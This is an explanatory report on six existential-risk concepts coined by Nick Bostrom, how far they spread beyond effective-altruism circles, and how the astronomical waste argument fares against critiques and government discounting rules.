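# Existential-risk concepts that stayed within their original community

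## The concepts, their community and how uptake is measured

Existential-risk research is the study of events that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. It became a field of its own in the 2000s, and the people who built it coined a good many terms along the way. Six of those terms share an origin, since the Swedish-born philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote or co-wrote the founding text of each one:

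- Maxipok is a rule of thumb for moral action: maximise the probability of an OK outcome, where an OK outcome is any that avoids existential catastrophe. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, proposed it.
- Astronomical waste is the value lost for as long as humanity puts off settling space with a very large, happy population. Bostrom set out the argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003).
- A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The term got its own essay, *What is a Singleton*, in 2006, although Bostrom had already used it in an appendix to the 2002 paper.
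- An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The founding paper, *Information Hazards*, dates from 2011, according to *Nick Bostrom—CV*.
- Technological maturity means having capabilities that give economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. The source is Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, which also restates maxipok.
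- The unilateralist's curse arises when each of several well-meaning actors can act alone: the most optimistic estimate decides, so the act happens too often. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, gave the published account, three years after their working paper *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (2013).

Maxipok, the singleton, technological maturity and astronomical waste (at least as an argument about policy) are said to have stayed within the existential-risk community. Information hazards and the unilateralist's curse supposedly spread to other fields. These reputations are hard to test, partly because "spread" can mean several different things.

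### Existential risk and the people who study it

Bostrom arrived at the idea of existential risk by sorting risks by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group at risk, from one person to all of humanity. Intensity is how badly the outcome would harm each member of that group. A harm is endurable if people can recover from it or find ways to cope, and terminal if it kills them or permanently cripples them. For example, a worldwide recession is global and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that its bad outcome would either annihilate the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

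The clause about potential is the contested part, because it allows for an existential catastrophe that leaves everyone alive. On Bostrom's account, a brutal regime that ruled the whole world for ten years would not qualify, because humanity could recover afterwards, while a permanent halt in technological development would. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) call the definition based on lost potential "ambiguous and ideologically idiosyncratic", but add that scholars tend to agree on what it covers: human extinction, a permanent collapse of global society, or a dystopian world regime that nobody can ever remove. A broader term, global catastrophic risk, covers serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, whether or not humanity recovers. Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković brought this term to prominence in a 2008 edited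 volume.

The concept of existential risk is older than the institution people associate with it, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Bostrom was at Yale when *Existential risks* came out in 2002, according to the Oxford repository's record of the paper. He was the institute's founding director from 2005 until it closed in April 2024, as his website states under *Media resources and contact information*. Many of the institute's readers and collaborators came from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Many effective altruists hold some version of longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority of our time.

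Much of the discussion takes place on forums. The Effective Altruism Forum hosts work on all kinds of existential risk, and the AI Alignment Forum hosts much of the technical work on AI. Jehn and colleagues describe such contributions as essentially lost to outsiders because scholarly search engines do not pick them up. The originating community consists of the researchers around the institute, the effective altruists and the forum writers. Its boundary is unclear because the research field and effective altruism only partly overlap, and because much of the criticism of existential-risk research comes from people who work in the field.

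All six concepts began in this community, and their popularity there does not distinguish those thought to have spread beyond it from the rest. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Nick Bostrom* links to pages on astronomical waste and the singleton as well as information hazards and the unilateralist's curse.

The community also commonly reasons in terms of expected value. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose one health programme will certainly save 10 lives, and another has a 1% chance of saving 2,000 lives and otherwise saves nobody. The expected number of lives saved is 10 for the first and 0.01 × 2,000 = 20 for the second. Someone who ranks actions by expected value therefore picks the second programme, despite the 99% chance that it saves nobody. Bostrom argues that when the entire future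 of humanity is at stake instead of 2,000 lives, even a fairly small reduction in existential risk has enormous expected value on many theories of value. People who find that step natural will also find several of the six concepts natural, while those who distrust it have less use for them.

### Term, idea and practice

Uptake of the term means that authors outside the original community use the word itself. Uptake of the idea means that outsiders use the same reasoning under another name, and that this reasoning can be traced to the source. Uptake in practice means that an institution changes a rule, procedure or decision with reference to the concept.

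The two broad risk terms, "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk", illustrate the difference between uptake in practice and uptake of a term. In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act led the research organisation RAND to produce an assessment of six hazards, from pandemics and nuclear war to supervolcanoes. This counts as uptake in practice because a legislature acted under the concept's own name and a government got a document that it would not otherwise have had. The Pact for the Future, adopted at a 2024 United Nations summit, explicitly mentions existential risks. But Jehn and colleagues judged in 2025 that much of the pact was still at the planning stage, so on that evidence it counts mainly as uptake of the term.

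Uptake of the idea is the hardest to establish. The Stern Review, a 2006 report for the British government on the economics of climate change, discussed possible human extinction as a morally acceptable reason for giving future benefits less weight. This is close to Bostrom's subject, but it would count as uptake only if he or his colleagues had influenced the review, and the resemblance alone is no evidence that they did.

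Citation counts measure none of these things well. The citation index CitEc lists about forty works that cite *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the 2013 paper that restates maxipok. Going by their titles, most deal with existential or catastrophic risk in some form: asteroid impacts, nuclear war, climate change, how to govern catastrophes. No title contains "maxipok" or "technological maturity". Some of the works have no visible connection with the subject, including three on how Vietnamese social scientists co-author papers. The list also includes a later article by Bostrom and two papers that his Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg co-wrote, which are citations from inside the originating community.

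A work's title doesn't show why it cites something, and a few of these works may well discuss maxipok in the body. Still, the total mostly measures the uptake of "existential risk" rather than of maxipok.

Citation counts can also understate uptake. When a biosecurity committee withholds a dangerous detail because it is an information hazard, that use of the concept doesn't appear in a journal's reference lists. A reader who first meets the singleton in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 bestseller, will probably cite the book rather than the 2006 essay. And a term that has become ordinary vocabulary in a field often appears there without a citation, so counts may understate the uptake of the most successful concepts the most.

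### What the 2025 bibliometric review found

Jehn and colleagues provide the most complete quantitative account of the field. On 3 July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works, for documents with the phrase "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" in the title, abstract or, where available, full text. They found 3,437.

They then grouped the documents by bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar when their reference lists overlap. A shared reference counts for less the more often the documents in the set cite it, so two papers that both cite an obscure technical report are grouped more closely than two that both cite the widely cited *Existential Risks*. About half of the documents were dropped because their references barely overlapped with the rest. The researchers read the titles and abstracts in each remaining cluster and removed the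 irrelevant ones by majority judgement, including some in which "existential risk" referred to a person's illness. This left 1,105 documents in ten clusters: foundations, artificial intelligence, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, food security and resilience, risk management, reasoning about risk, and emerging biotechnologies.

The literature grew from about 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. These counts still include some false positives and passing mentions, but a separate, hand-tagged bibliography shows the same upward trend. Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contribute around 60% of the publications. In the foundations and food-security clusters, a small group writes most of the documents, and many of the most prolific authors work or used to work at four organisations: the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, the Global Catastrophic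 Risk Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, and the Future of Humanity Institute.

Many other disciplines use the terms "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk", but often only as a point for discussion and seldom as the main subject. Research on feeding people after a global catastrophe is the exception, because the foundational texts directly inspired it. Most documents in the pandemics cluster use "existential risk" as a general description of danger rather than in Bostrom's sense. Elsewhere, authors apply the phrase to a single human being or to an industrial sector. "Global catastrophic risk", by contrast, nearly always keeps its original meaning, so the researchers recommend it.

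Some of the six concepts have names made of ordinary words, which can appear throughout the literature without referring to the concept. "Maxipok" is a coined word, so a search for it would return very few irrelevant results. But mathematicians use "singleton" for a set with one element, and engineers or business analysts might use "technological maturity" without having Bostrom's meaning in mind. A raw count of those two terms would mostly capture uses unrelated to existential risk.

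Jehn and colleagues searched for "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk", neither of which is one of the six concepts. A paper on information hazards in a biosecurity journal enters their data only if it also mentions one of those terms, and the more fully biosecurity researchers adopt the concept, the less reason they have to do so. The researchers note that the search missed one of their own studies, on seaweed as food after a nuclear war, because it uses neither term. The data also exclude the forums. They are therefore thinnest on the community's own conversation and on work by outsiders with no interest in existential risk as such, the two areas that matter most here.

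*Astronomical Waste* appears in the foundations cluster. We can infer little about its readership from this, because bibliographic coupling groups documents by what they cite, and we are asking who cites the paper and why.

All the researchers who sorted the review's clusters had previous experience or publications in the field, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism, paid for the work. Insiders have some motive to overstate their field's reach, which makes the review's conclusion that the field is "still partially isolated" from other research communities more credible.

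### Citation counts for the six source texts

Citation counts for the six source texts, all taken from one database on one date, would still be useful as a rough check, but this report has none. AcademicInfluence.com's profile *Nick Bostrom* lists a number beside each of the six texts. It gives no date and names no database, so the numbers can't be used for this check.

Breakdowns by discipline are no more reliable. Rankless' *Nick Bostrom*, a profile built on OpenAlex data, covers 47 papers, although Bostrom's own website credits him with more than 200 publications. It assigns 22 of the 47 to space science and extraterrestrial life, which wrongly suggests that he is largely an astronomer. The profile carries a warning about incomplete records and uneven journal indexing. The 2025 review uses the same database, so its totals deserve some of the same caution.

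Even accurate citation counts would need adjusting, because the 2002 paper has had fourteen more years to collect citations than the 2016 article on the unilateralist's curse, and people who discuss the curse may cite the working paper instead. The remaining evidence takes longer to gather: texts in which outsiders use a concept, the words they choose for it, and any decision that changed as a result.

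### Six concepts, one author

The main strength of this comparison is that all six concepts come from Bostrom, so the author's reputation, style and circle of colleagues stay roughly the same from case to case. If the terms had come from people who were not equally well known, fame alone might explain why some spread further than others. Some differences remain. The unilateralist's curse has two co-authors, the texts span fourteen years, and they appeared in journals with quite different readers, from the moral philosophers of *Utilitas* to the policy specialists of *Global Policy*. Still, any explanation that credits Bostrom's standing for the spread of his terms would have to account for why maxipok stayed within its original community.

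The weakness is that the six concepts were chosen because their fates already seemed to differ. With so few cases, this makes an explanation hard to trust, because one that fits is easy to find. There are 15 ways to choose two concepts out of six, so a feature that belongs to exactly two of them and has nothing to do with spreading still has a 1 in 15 chance of belonging to the two that are supposed to have spread. Someone who tries 15 such features should expect about one perfect match by luck.

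Six hand-picked cases also cannot show how often concepts from this community spread beyond it. Bostrom and his colleagues coined many more. The same wiki entry that links to the singleton and the unilateralist's curse also links to "crucial consideration", "oracle AI" and the "technological completion conjecture", and a fair estimate would require tracking those as well.

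## The astronomical waste argument

Stars radiate energy into empty space, and a very advanced civilisation could use that energy to support people living happy lives. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that humanity loses trillions of potential lives for every second it delays doing so. He argued that anyone troubled by this loss should work on preventing extinction instead of hurrying into space.

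### From unused stars to lost lives

Bostrom counts only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and assumes it contains about ten trillion (10^13) stars. He gives two estimates of how many people those stars could support.

The cautious estimate assumes ordinary biological humans. If about 10^10 of them could live around an average star, the supercluster's 10^13 stars could hold 10^23 people at a time. If each life lasts roughly a century, a century of delay means losing 10^23 potential lives. A century has about 3 × 10^9 seconds, so the loss is more than 10^13 lives per second.

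The larger estimate allows for people who exist as computer simulations of human minds. Based on speculative designs for computers built around a star, Bostrom assumes that each star could support 10^42 operations per second and that simulating one human brain takes about 10^17. For 10^13 stars, that gives 10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38 minds at once, and a loss of 10^38 lives per century, or about 10^29 per second. He also mentions Ćirković's estimate of at least 10^46 lives per century, but sets it aside because it assumes that people could use all the lost energy productively, which no known technology comes close to doing.

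Bostrom needs three moral premises to get from lost lives to lost value. The lives would have to be worth living, which he considers a weak assumption about a civilisation able to settle a supercluster. Value must add up across lives, so that one person's happiness counts for no less because many others are happy too. And it can't matter much when the lives take place. Utilitarians, who judge actions by the total welfare they produce, usually accept all three. Bostrom thinks many other people should too, including those who value friendship or noble character for their own sake, because the conclusion only requires that some significant part of what is valuable adds up in this way. He also thinks the conclusion survives some discounting of future welfare, though perhaps not at the rates governments use.

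### From speed to safety

Bostrom argues that the risk of humanity never settling space matters far more than a delay in settling it. There is still a strong case for speed, because settling the supercluster one second earlier would add 10^29 lives, or 10^13 on the cautious estimate, and few charities could do as much good.

If humanity has probability P of reaching a usable future that lasts T years and yields the same value every year, the expected value of that future is proportional to P × T. A delay of d years that raises P by one percentage point breaks even when (P + 0.01) × (T − d) = P × T, which gives d = 0.01 × T ÷ (P + 0.01). If T is a billion years and the survival probability rises from 99% to 100%, d is 10 million years. If it rises from 80% to 81%, d is about 12.3 million years, because the extra point is a larger share of the total. Bostrom's figure is "over 10 million years".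 He doesn't show the calculation, but he points out that galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could realistically cause would last years or decades.

The number of lives per second cancels out of this calculation, so the choice between speed and safety depends on how long the future lasts, not on how many people live in it. A reader who finds 10^29 lives per second absurd can still accept that safety should come before speed. The huge populations do matter when we compare existential risk with other causes, such as malaria or poverty.

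The EA Forum's wiki entry *Astronomical waste* supports the same conclusion with a different argument. The universe is about 10 billion years old, so we shouldn't expect its resources to decay by much more than one part in 10 billion per year. A decade of delay therefore wastes about a billionth of the attainable value. A 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe over the same decade reduces the expected value by a thousandth, which is a million times as much.

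Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should treat reducing existential risk as priority "number one, two, three and four". This is close to maxipok, which he had proposed a year earlier.

### The estimates of 2013

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom estimated the size of the whole future that an existential catastrophe would destroy, under three sets of assumptions:

| Assumption | Size of the future |
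| --- | --- |
| A billion people live on Earth for a billion years | 10^16 lives |
| Biological humans settle the accessible universe | 10^34 life-years |
| Most minds run on computers | 10^54 life-years, or 10^52 lives |

The first figure comes from multiplying 10^9 people by 10^9 years, which gives 10^18 life-years, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Bostrom then considers cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^-8. The expected gain is 10^-8 × 10^16 = 10^8 lives, a hundred times the gain from saving a million people.

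If simulated minds count, much smaller reductions in existential risk are enough. Bostrom assigns only a 1% chance to the estimate of 10^52 lives and considers cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10^-20. The expected gain is 0.01 × 10^52 × 10^-20 = 10^30 lives. Bostrom instead gives a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20, which is ten billion times less than his inputs imply. He writes that one might therefore argue that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion people for certain.

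### Delay or extinction

The 2003 paper is subtitled *The Opportunity Cost of Delayed Technological Development*, but later writers mostly use "astronomical waste" for the loss from never settling space at all. The EA Forum entry quotes Carl Shulman writing in 2012 about the expected astronomical waste if an asteroid wiped out humanity, and Siebe Rozendal writing in 2019 that extinction would be an "astronomical waste". The entry suggests calling this second meaning "astronomical stakes", which Bostrom used as the title of a 2015 talk.

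The drift is understandable, since Bostrom discusses the losses from delay only to argue that extinction matters more. It also affects how philosophers cite him. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* cites the 2003 paper in one footnote among works on reducing existential risk, and in another for an example of a strategy for speeding up progress.

The idea that extinction destroys an enormous future is older than Bostrom's paper. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. Parfit held that the difference between the two wars is much greater, because only the war that kills everyone ends the rest of human history. An outsider who makes this argument may well have got it from Parfit.

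Philosophers also tend to discuss the argument under other names. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) attacks the "astronomical value thesis", and Tarsney assesses longtermism. They published in *Philosophy and Public Affairs* and *Synthese*, two general philosophy journals, so the reasoning has reached academic philosophy. But both worked on the subject for the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre with close ties to effective altruism, so their papers are weak evidence that the argument has spread among outsiders.

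### People who will never exist

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody. People who never exist lose nothing, so an empty supercluster harms no one, and nearly all of the 10^29 lives per second no longer count as a loss.

Bostrom dealt with this objection in the 2003 paper. Even if none of the six billion people alive at the time would live to see space settled, each would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. He puts that loss in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease, which would make existential risk a very important cause but not an overriding one.

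However, Bostrom also thinks it would be overconfident to give less than a 1% chance that new medicine will keep some people now living alive long enough to enjoy a settled universe. If extra years and greater mental powers don't lose their value as they accumulate, a 1% chance of billions of years is worth an astronomical amount to those people. But they will live that long only if progress is fast. A person-affecting utilitarian must therefore weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of extinction. In this reply, Bostrom keeps the astronomical stakes but gives up the claim that safety always takes priority over speed.

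In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) examines this balance for the launch of superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans. He counts only the effects on people now alive and leaves out what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds.

In his simplest model, the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have on average 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine could keep everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x is below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the assumed gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40,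 and the threshold would fall to about 33%.

A second model allows for waiting. Safety research reduces the risk by a constant fraction each year, while people go on dying at the normal rate. The best waiting time is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)],

where p₀ is the risk of catastrophe today, r is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the formula gives a wait of 9.4 years, with a risk of about 19% still remaining at launch. If it starts at 20%, the best wait is about eight months. At 5%, the model favours launching immediately.

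These waits are very short next to the 10 million years of delay that "Astronomical Waste" (2003) considered worth accepting to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. Most of the difference comes from whether future generations count. If they do, losing them would be far worse than waiting. If only living people count, a long wait has much less to offer, because most of them will be dead within a few decades anyway.

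Bostrom adds that caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the best wait, while giving priority to people who are old, sick or poor shortens it. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the actual system to study, so he favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He warns that a badly managed pause could backfire, and says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

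Bostrom has not withdrawn the 2003 argument. He cites it in a footnote as showing that very long delays can be best from an impersonal perspective, which also counts possible future people. He had planned to include that perspective, but in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he says he set it aside for future work that "might never get done".

### If the risk stays high

Thorstad accepts that future people count and that their welfare can be added together. He objects that people who think existential risk is high have less reason to expect an enormous future.

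In his simplest model, every century has the same value v and the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which equals four centuries' worth of value at a risk of 20% per century and 999 centuries' worth at 0.1%.

If someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, humanity's chance of surviving the century goes up by f × r. Survival is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything after it, or v/r in total. The action is therefore worth f × r × v/r = f × v. Even removing this century's risk entirely (f = 1) adds only the value of one century, because the same danger returns in the next.

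Persistent risk also undermines the case for putting safety ahead of speed. Suppose that the 20% risk per century continues forever and that nearly all value comes after the settlement of space. Raising this century's survival chance from 80% to 81% multiplies expected value by 81/80. Each century of delay multiplies it by 0.8, because humanity may die out in the meantime. On these assumptions, a delay of about five and a half years cancels the gain from the added percentage point, compared with 10 million years in Bostrom's trade-off. His trade-off therefore holds only if the risk falls to almost zero after the dangerous period.

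In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) makes a related objection to the 10^16 calculation. Bostrom's reduction of 10^-8 applies to the total risk over a billion years, or ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a 10^-8 chance of surviving that long, the risk per century must be no higher than about 1.8 in a million. (Thorstad prints 1.6, but his formula gives 1.8.) That is roughly a hundred thousand times lower than the 15–20% that many longtermists estimate for this century. This seemingly tiny reduction may therefore require an enormous improvement in safety, most of it in centuries we can't control.

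The usual reply is the time of perils hypothesis, that risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries. Thorstad agrees that this could rescue the argument. With a 20% risk for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the later risk is 0.01%, the same cut is worth 160. But if the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the value drops to a tenth of a century in both cases, because humanity will probably not live to see the safe period.

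Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far or so soon. Some authors hope that humanity will become wiser, but he thinks their accounts lack detail. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as societies get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that the main dangers come from new technology rather than from consumption, and that countries underinvest in safety because much of the benefit goes to others. The one possibility he leaves open is that advanced AI might put civilisation under a single authority able to manage every existential risk. The astronomical waste argument would then depend on something like Bostrom's singleton.

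### Predicting effects on the far future

Even if the future is enormous, it may be impossible to know which actions would improve it. Tarsney gives several reasons for doubt. Political and economic experts often forecast little better than chance, and they become less accurate the further ahead they look. Human societies may also be chaotic, so that small, unnoticed differences lead to very different outcomes. And there are few historical examples of anyone correctly predicting the effects of their actions even a few centuries ahead.

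His answer is that some actions require much less foresight than others. One can try to bring about a better state of the world that will last, when the worse alternative would also have lasted. Preventing extinction fits unusually well, since an extinct species stays extinct. It requires predicting only that some good will come of people existing in the year 10,000, not what they will do.

To test this, Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Vitamin A supplements would save about 333 lives, which he counts as 10,000 years of healthy life. For work on existential risk, he makes the deliberately cautious assumption that the money raises humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 × 10^-14. In a model where humanity eventually spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, work on existential risk is the better choice if the yearly chance that some later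 event wipes out the benefit is below about 0.000135. That threshold is about 1.3% per century, so a permanent risk of 20% per century would far exceed it.

The comparison is much closer if humanity stays on Earth. The first estimate from 2013 amounts to 10^18 life-years, and 2 × 10^-14 of that is 20,000 life-years, only twice the benefit of the vitamin A supplements. This figure also assumes no further risk for a billion years.

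Nobody knows how risky the far future will be or whether humanity will settle space. When Tarsney accounts for this uncertainty, the case for longtermism gets stronger, because even a small chance of a safe, vast future adds a huge amount of expected value. But on some plausible views of the world, the case then depends on tiny probabilities.

### Tiny probabilities of huge value

Critics call this kind of reasoning "Pascalian", after Blaise Pascal's argument that a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven outweighs any earthly sacrifice. Taken literally, the 2013 calculation implies that someone who could save a billion people for certain should let them die if doing so would reduce existential risk by 10^-20. Many people conclude that something is wrong with ranking actions by expected value when the probabilities are this small.

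One reply is that the probability of an existential catastrophe isn't tiny. Bostrom reports that estimates of 10–20% for this century are fairly typical among those who have studied the question, and a large international effort might reduce that by whole percentage points. This reply works for humanity as a whole, and perhaps for a large government, but it is weaker for Tarsney's donor, whose $1 million changes the probability by 2 × 10^-14.

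Defenders can respond that small contributions add up. If a million people each ignored a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a disaster, they might together ignore a very good chance. This is a good reason for a donor not to dismiss a small reduction in a large risk. But it doesn't apply to the chance that the future will be astronomically large, which doesn't add up across donors because they all share the same future.

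## The astronomical waste argument in public policy

A government that fully accepted the astronomical waste argument would put reducing existential risk ahead of almost everything else it spends money on, including hospitals and pensions. Governments usually appraise projects by cost-benefit analysis instead. Officials put a money value on what a project would achieve, compare it with the cost, and give effects in later years less weight than effects today. This discounting removes most of the future value that Bostrom's argument depends on.

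### Discounting

At a discount rate of 3% a year, a benefit that arrives in t years is worth 1/1.03^t as much as the same benefit today. If it arrives in 500 years, it is worth about 0.00004% as much. The table shows the present value of a $1 trillion benefit at four constant rates, all of which have appeared in US guidance.

| Annual rate | $1 trillion in 100 years | $1 trillion in 500 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
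| 7% | $1.2 billion | a fifth of a cent |
| 3% | $52 billion | $381,000 |
| 2% | $138 billion | $50 million |
| 1.1% | $335 billion | $4.2 billion |

Discounting future lives at 3% a year makes Bostrom's numbers far smaller. At that rate, a benefit that stays the same every year forever is worth only 1/0.03, or about 33, years of that benefit. His smallest future, 10^16 lives over a billion years, averages 10^7 lives a year, so its discounted total is about 3.3 × 10^8 lives. Settling space adds little, because the 10^38 lives per century that he thought the Virgo Supercluster could support count for less than one present life if they are 3,000 years in the future.

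Governments have several reasons to discount, and some have nothing to do with caring less about future people. The British rules are in the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to appraising public projects. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* uses these values for the first 30 years:

r = δ + L + μg = 0.5% + 1% + (1 × 2%) = 3.5%

Here δ is pure time preference, the impatience to have benefits now rather than later. L is an allowance for catastrophic and systemic risks, g is the expected growth in consumption per head, and μ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

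Only δ conflicts directly with Bostrom's premise that it can't matter much when a life takes place. The growth term reflects the idea that an extra pound does less for someone who is already rich. The term is reasonable over a few decades, but 2% growth for 500 years would make people about 20,000 times richer than they are now, and nobody can assume such growth for a billion years. The term also seems irrelevant to health, so British officials leave it out when they discount health benefits, which gives a rate of 1.5%, according to *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review*. At a constant 1.5%, a life saved in 500 years would count for about 0.06% as much as a life saved today.

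The Treasury also uses lower discount rates after the first 30 years and, for very long-term projects, tests what happens if δ is zero. It has additional guidance for projects that irreversibly shift a lot of wealth between generations over more than 50 years. Some stakeholders were still unhappy with the approach, so HM Treasury (2025) committed to an independent review. HM Treasury's *Chief Secretary appoints experts to lead review of Green Book discount rate* announced that Mark Freeman and Ben Groom would lead the review, to check that the government takes "a fair view" of long-term benefits. The review's conclusions came out on 30 June 2026, and it describes 3.5% as the current rate.

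US agencies follow Circular A-4, the White House budget office's instructions for analysing regulations. The 2003 version uses discount rates of 3% and 7%. A 2023 revision lowered the main rate to 2% and, as the National Law Review reported, added a schedule of long-term rates that fell to 1.1% for effects in 2164 to 2172. The revision applied to newly proposed rules from March 2024, but the budget office rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

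EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* argues that the 2% discount rate made analyses much more favourable to policies that protect future generations. That is true of climate policy over the next century or two, where results differ enormously between 2% and 7%. But the lower rate makes little difference to the astronomical waste argument, because even at 2%, a benefit 500 years away keeps only 0.005% of its weight.

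### Catastrophe as a reason to care less

The British formula treats the risk of catastrophe as a reason to give the future less weight. Its term L covers disruptions not directly connected with the project, such as natural disasters, plus a small premium for systemic risk. HM Treasury concludes that if L is high, society should consume relatively more in the near term.

*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in an economic model. People can partly make up for their own mortality by caring about their children, but extinction removes the children too. A higher risk of extinction therefore makes a society more impatient and weakens its incentive to invest in preventing extinction. This resembles Thorstad's objection that a dangerous future is worth less to protect, although the effect in this model works through the discount rate.

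L is a poor guide to projects that would make catastrophe less likely, because it is a fixed estimate of the danger. If a project permanently reduced L from 1% to 0.9%, the discount rate would fall from 3.5% to 3.4%, and the value of a constant stream of benefits would rise by about 3%, from 28.6 to 29.4 years' worth. If L were the only reason to discount, the same project would raise the value from 100 to 111 years' worth. An official who left L at 1% would miss both gains.

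These rules make it hard for an official to justify spending by the value of astronomically many future lives. Governments can justify action against catastrophe with much weaker assumptions. The assessment that the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act called for didn't require an estimate of how many people might live in other galaxies. Climate policy comes closer to using the astronomical waste argument. The Biden administration counted harm to people in other countries when it estimated the cost of carbon emissions, and its 2023 circular gave later generations more weight than before. Both changes still used discounted cost-benefit analysis.

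### Saving people who are alive now

A simpler case for preventing catastrophes is based only on the people they would kill. It uses the value of a statistical life. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to reduce their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Economists estimate such figures by asking people directly, or by looking at what they pay for smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs.

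If a programme makes the death of all 330 million Americans 0.1 percentage points less likely, it saves 0.001 × 330 million = 330,000 lives in expectation. At $10 million each, those lives are worth $3.3 trillion, not counting future generations.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley make this case with more cautious assumptions. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, and define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. With a world population below 9 billion, each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points over the next decade therefore saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.

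They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range for 2021, when its main figure was $11.8 million. This puts the benefits at $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the government pays all the costs at once and gets the benefits only after ten years. Discounting at 7% reduces the benefits to $646 billion. The measures they propose include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, and research on AI safety. Together, these would cost less than $400 billion, or about $1,200 per American over the decade.

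About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive. Counting only those life-years still leaves about $517 billion in benefits. With the department's main figure, a 3% discount rate, and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The weak point is the estimate that the programme would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds like ours and judge whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They don't derive the number from the individual measures. On their most cautious assumptions, the programme breaks even at about 0.06 percentage points, so the argument fails if the true reduction is much smaller than they estimate.

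Whether the programme could plausibly reduce risk by the required amount depends on how dangerous the next decade will be. Most of the risk estimates come from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, a leading figure in effective altruism: over the next century, 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of about 1.85% per decade, of which the programme would need to remove only a twentieth. If the true risk were 0.1% per decade, the programme would have to remove all of it. So although the calculation doesn't rely on the enormous future, it still relies on risk estimates from the same community.

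Shulman and Thornley have a better argument for the pandemic measures. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. At that cost, reducing the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures would cost. Pandemics of that size happen about once a century, so the measures would have to cut the risk by a fifth, and the argument does not depend on forecasting an unprecedented disaster.

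### What longtermists should ask of governments

Shulman is among the writers who have used "astronomical waste" to refer to extinction, but he and Thornley now argue that longtermists should not urge democratic governments to do more than cost-benefit analysis and citizens' own moral concerns support.

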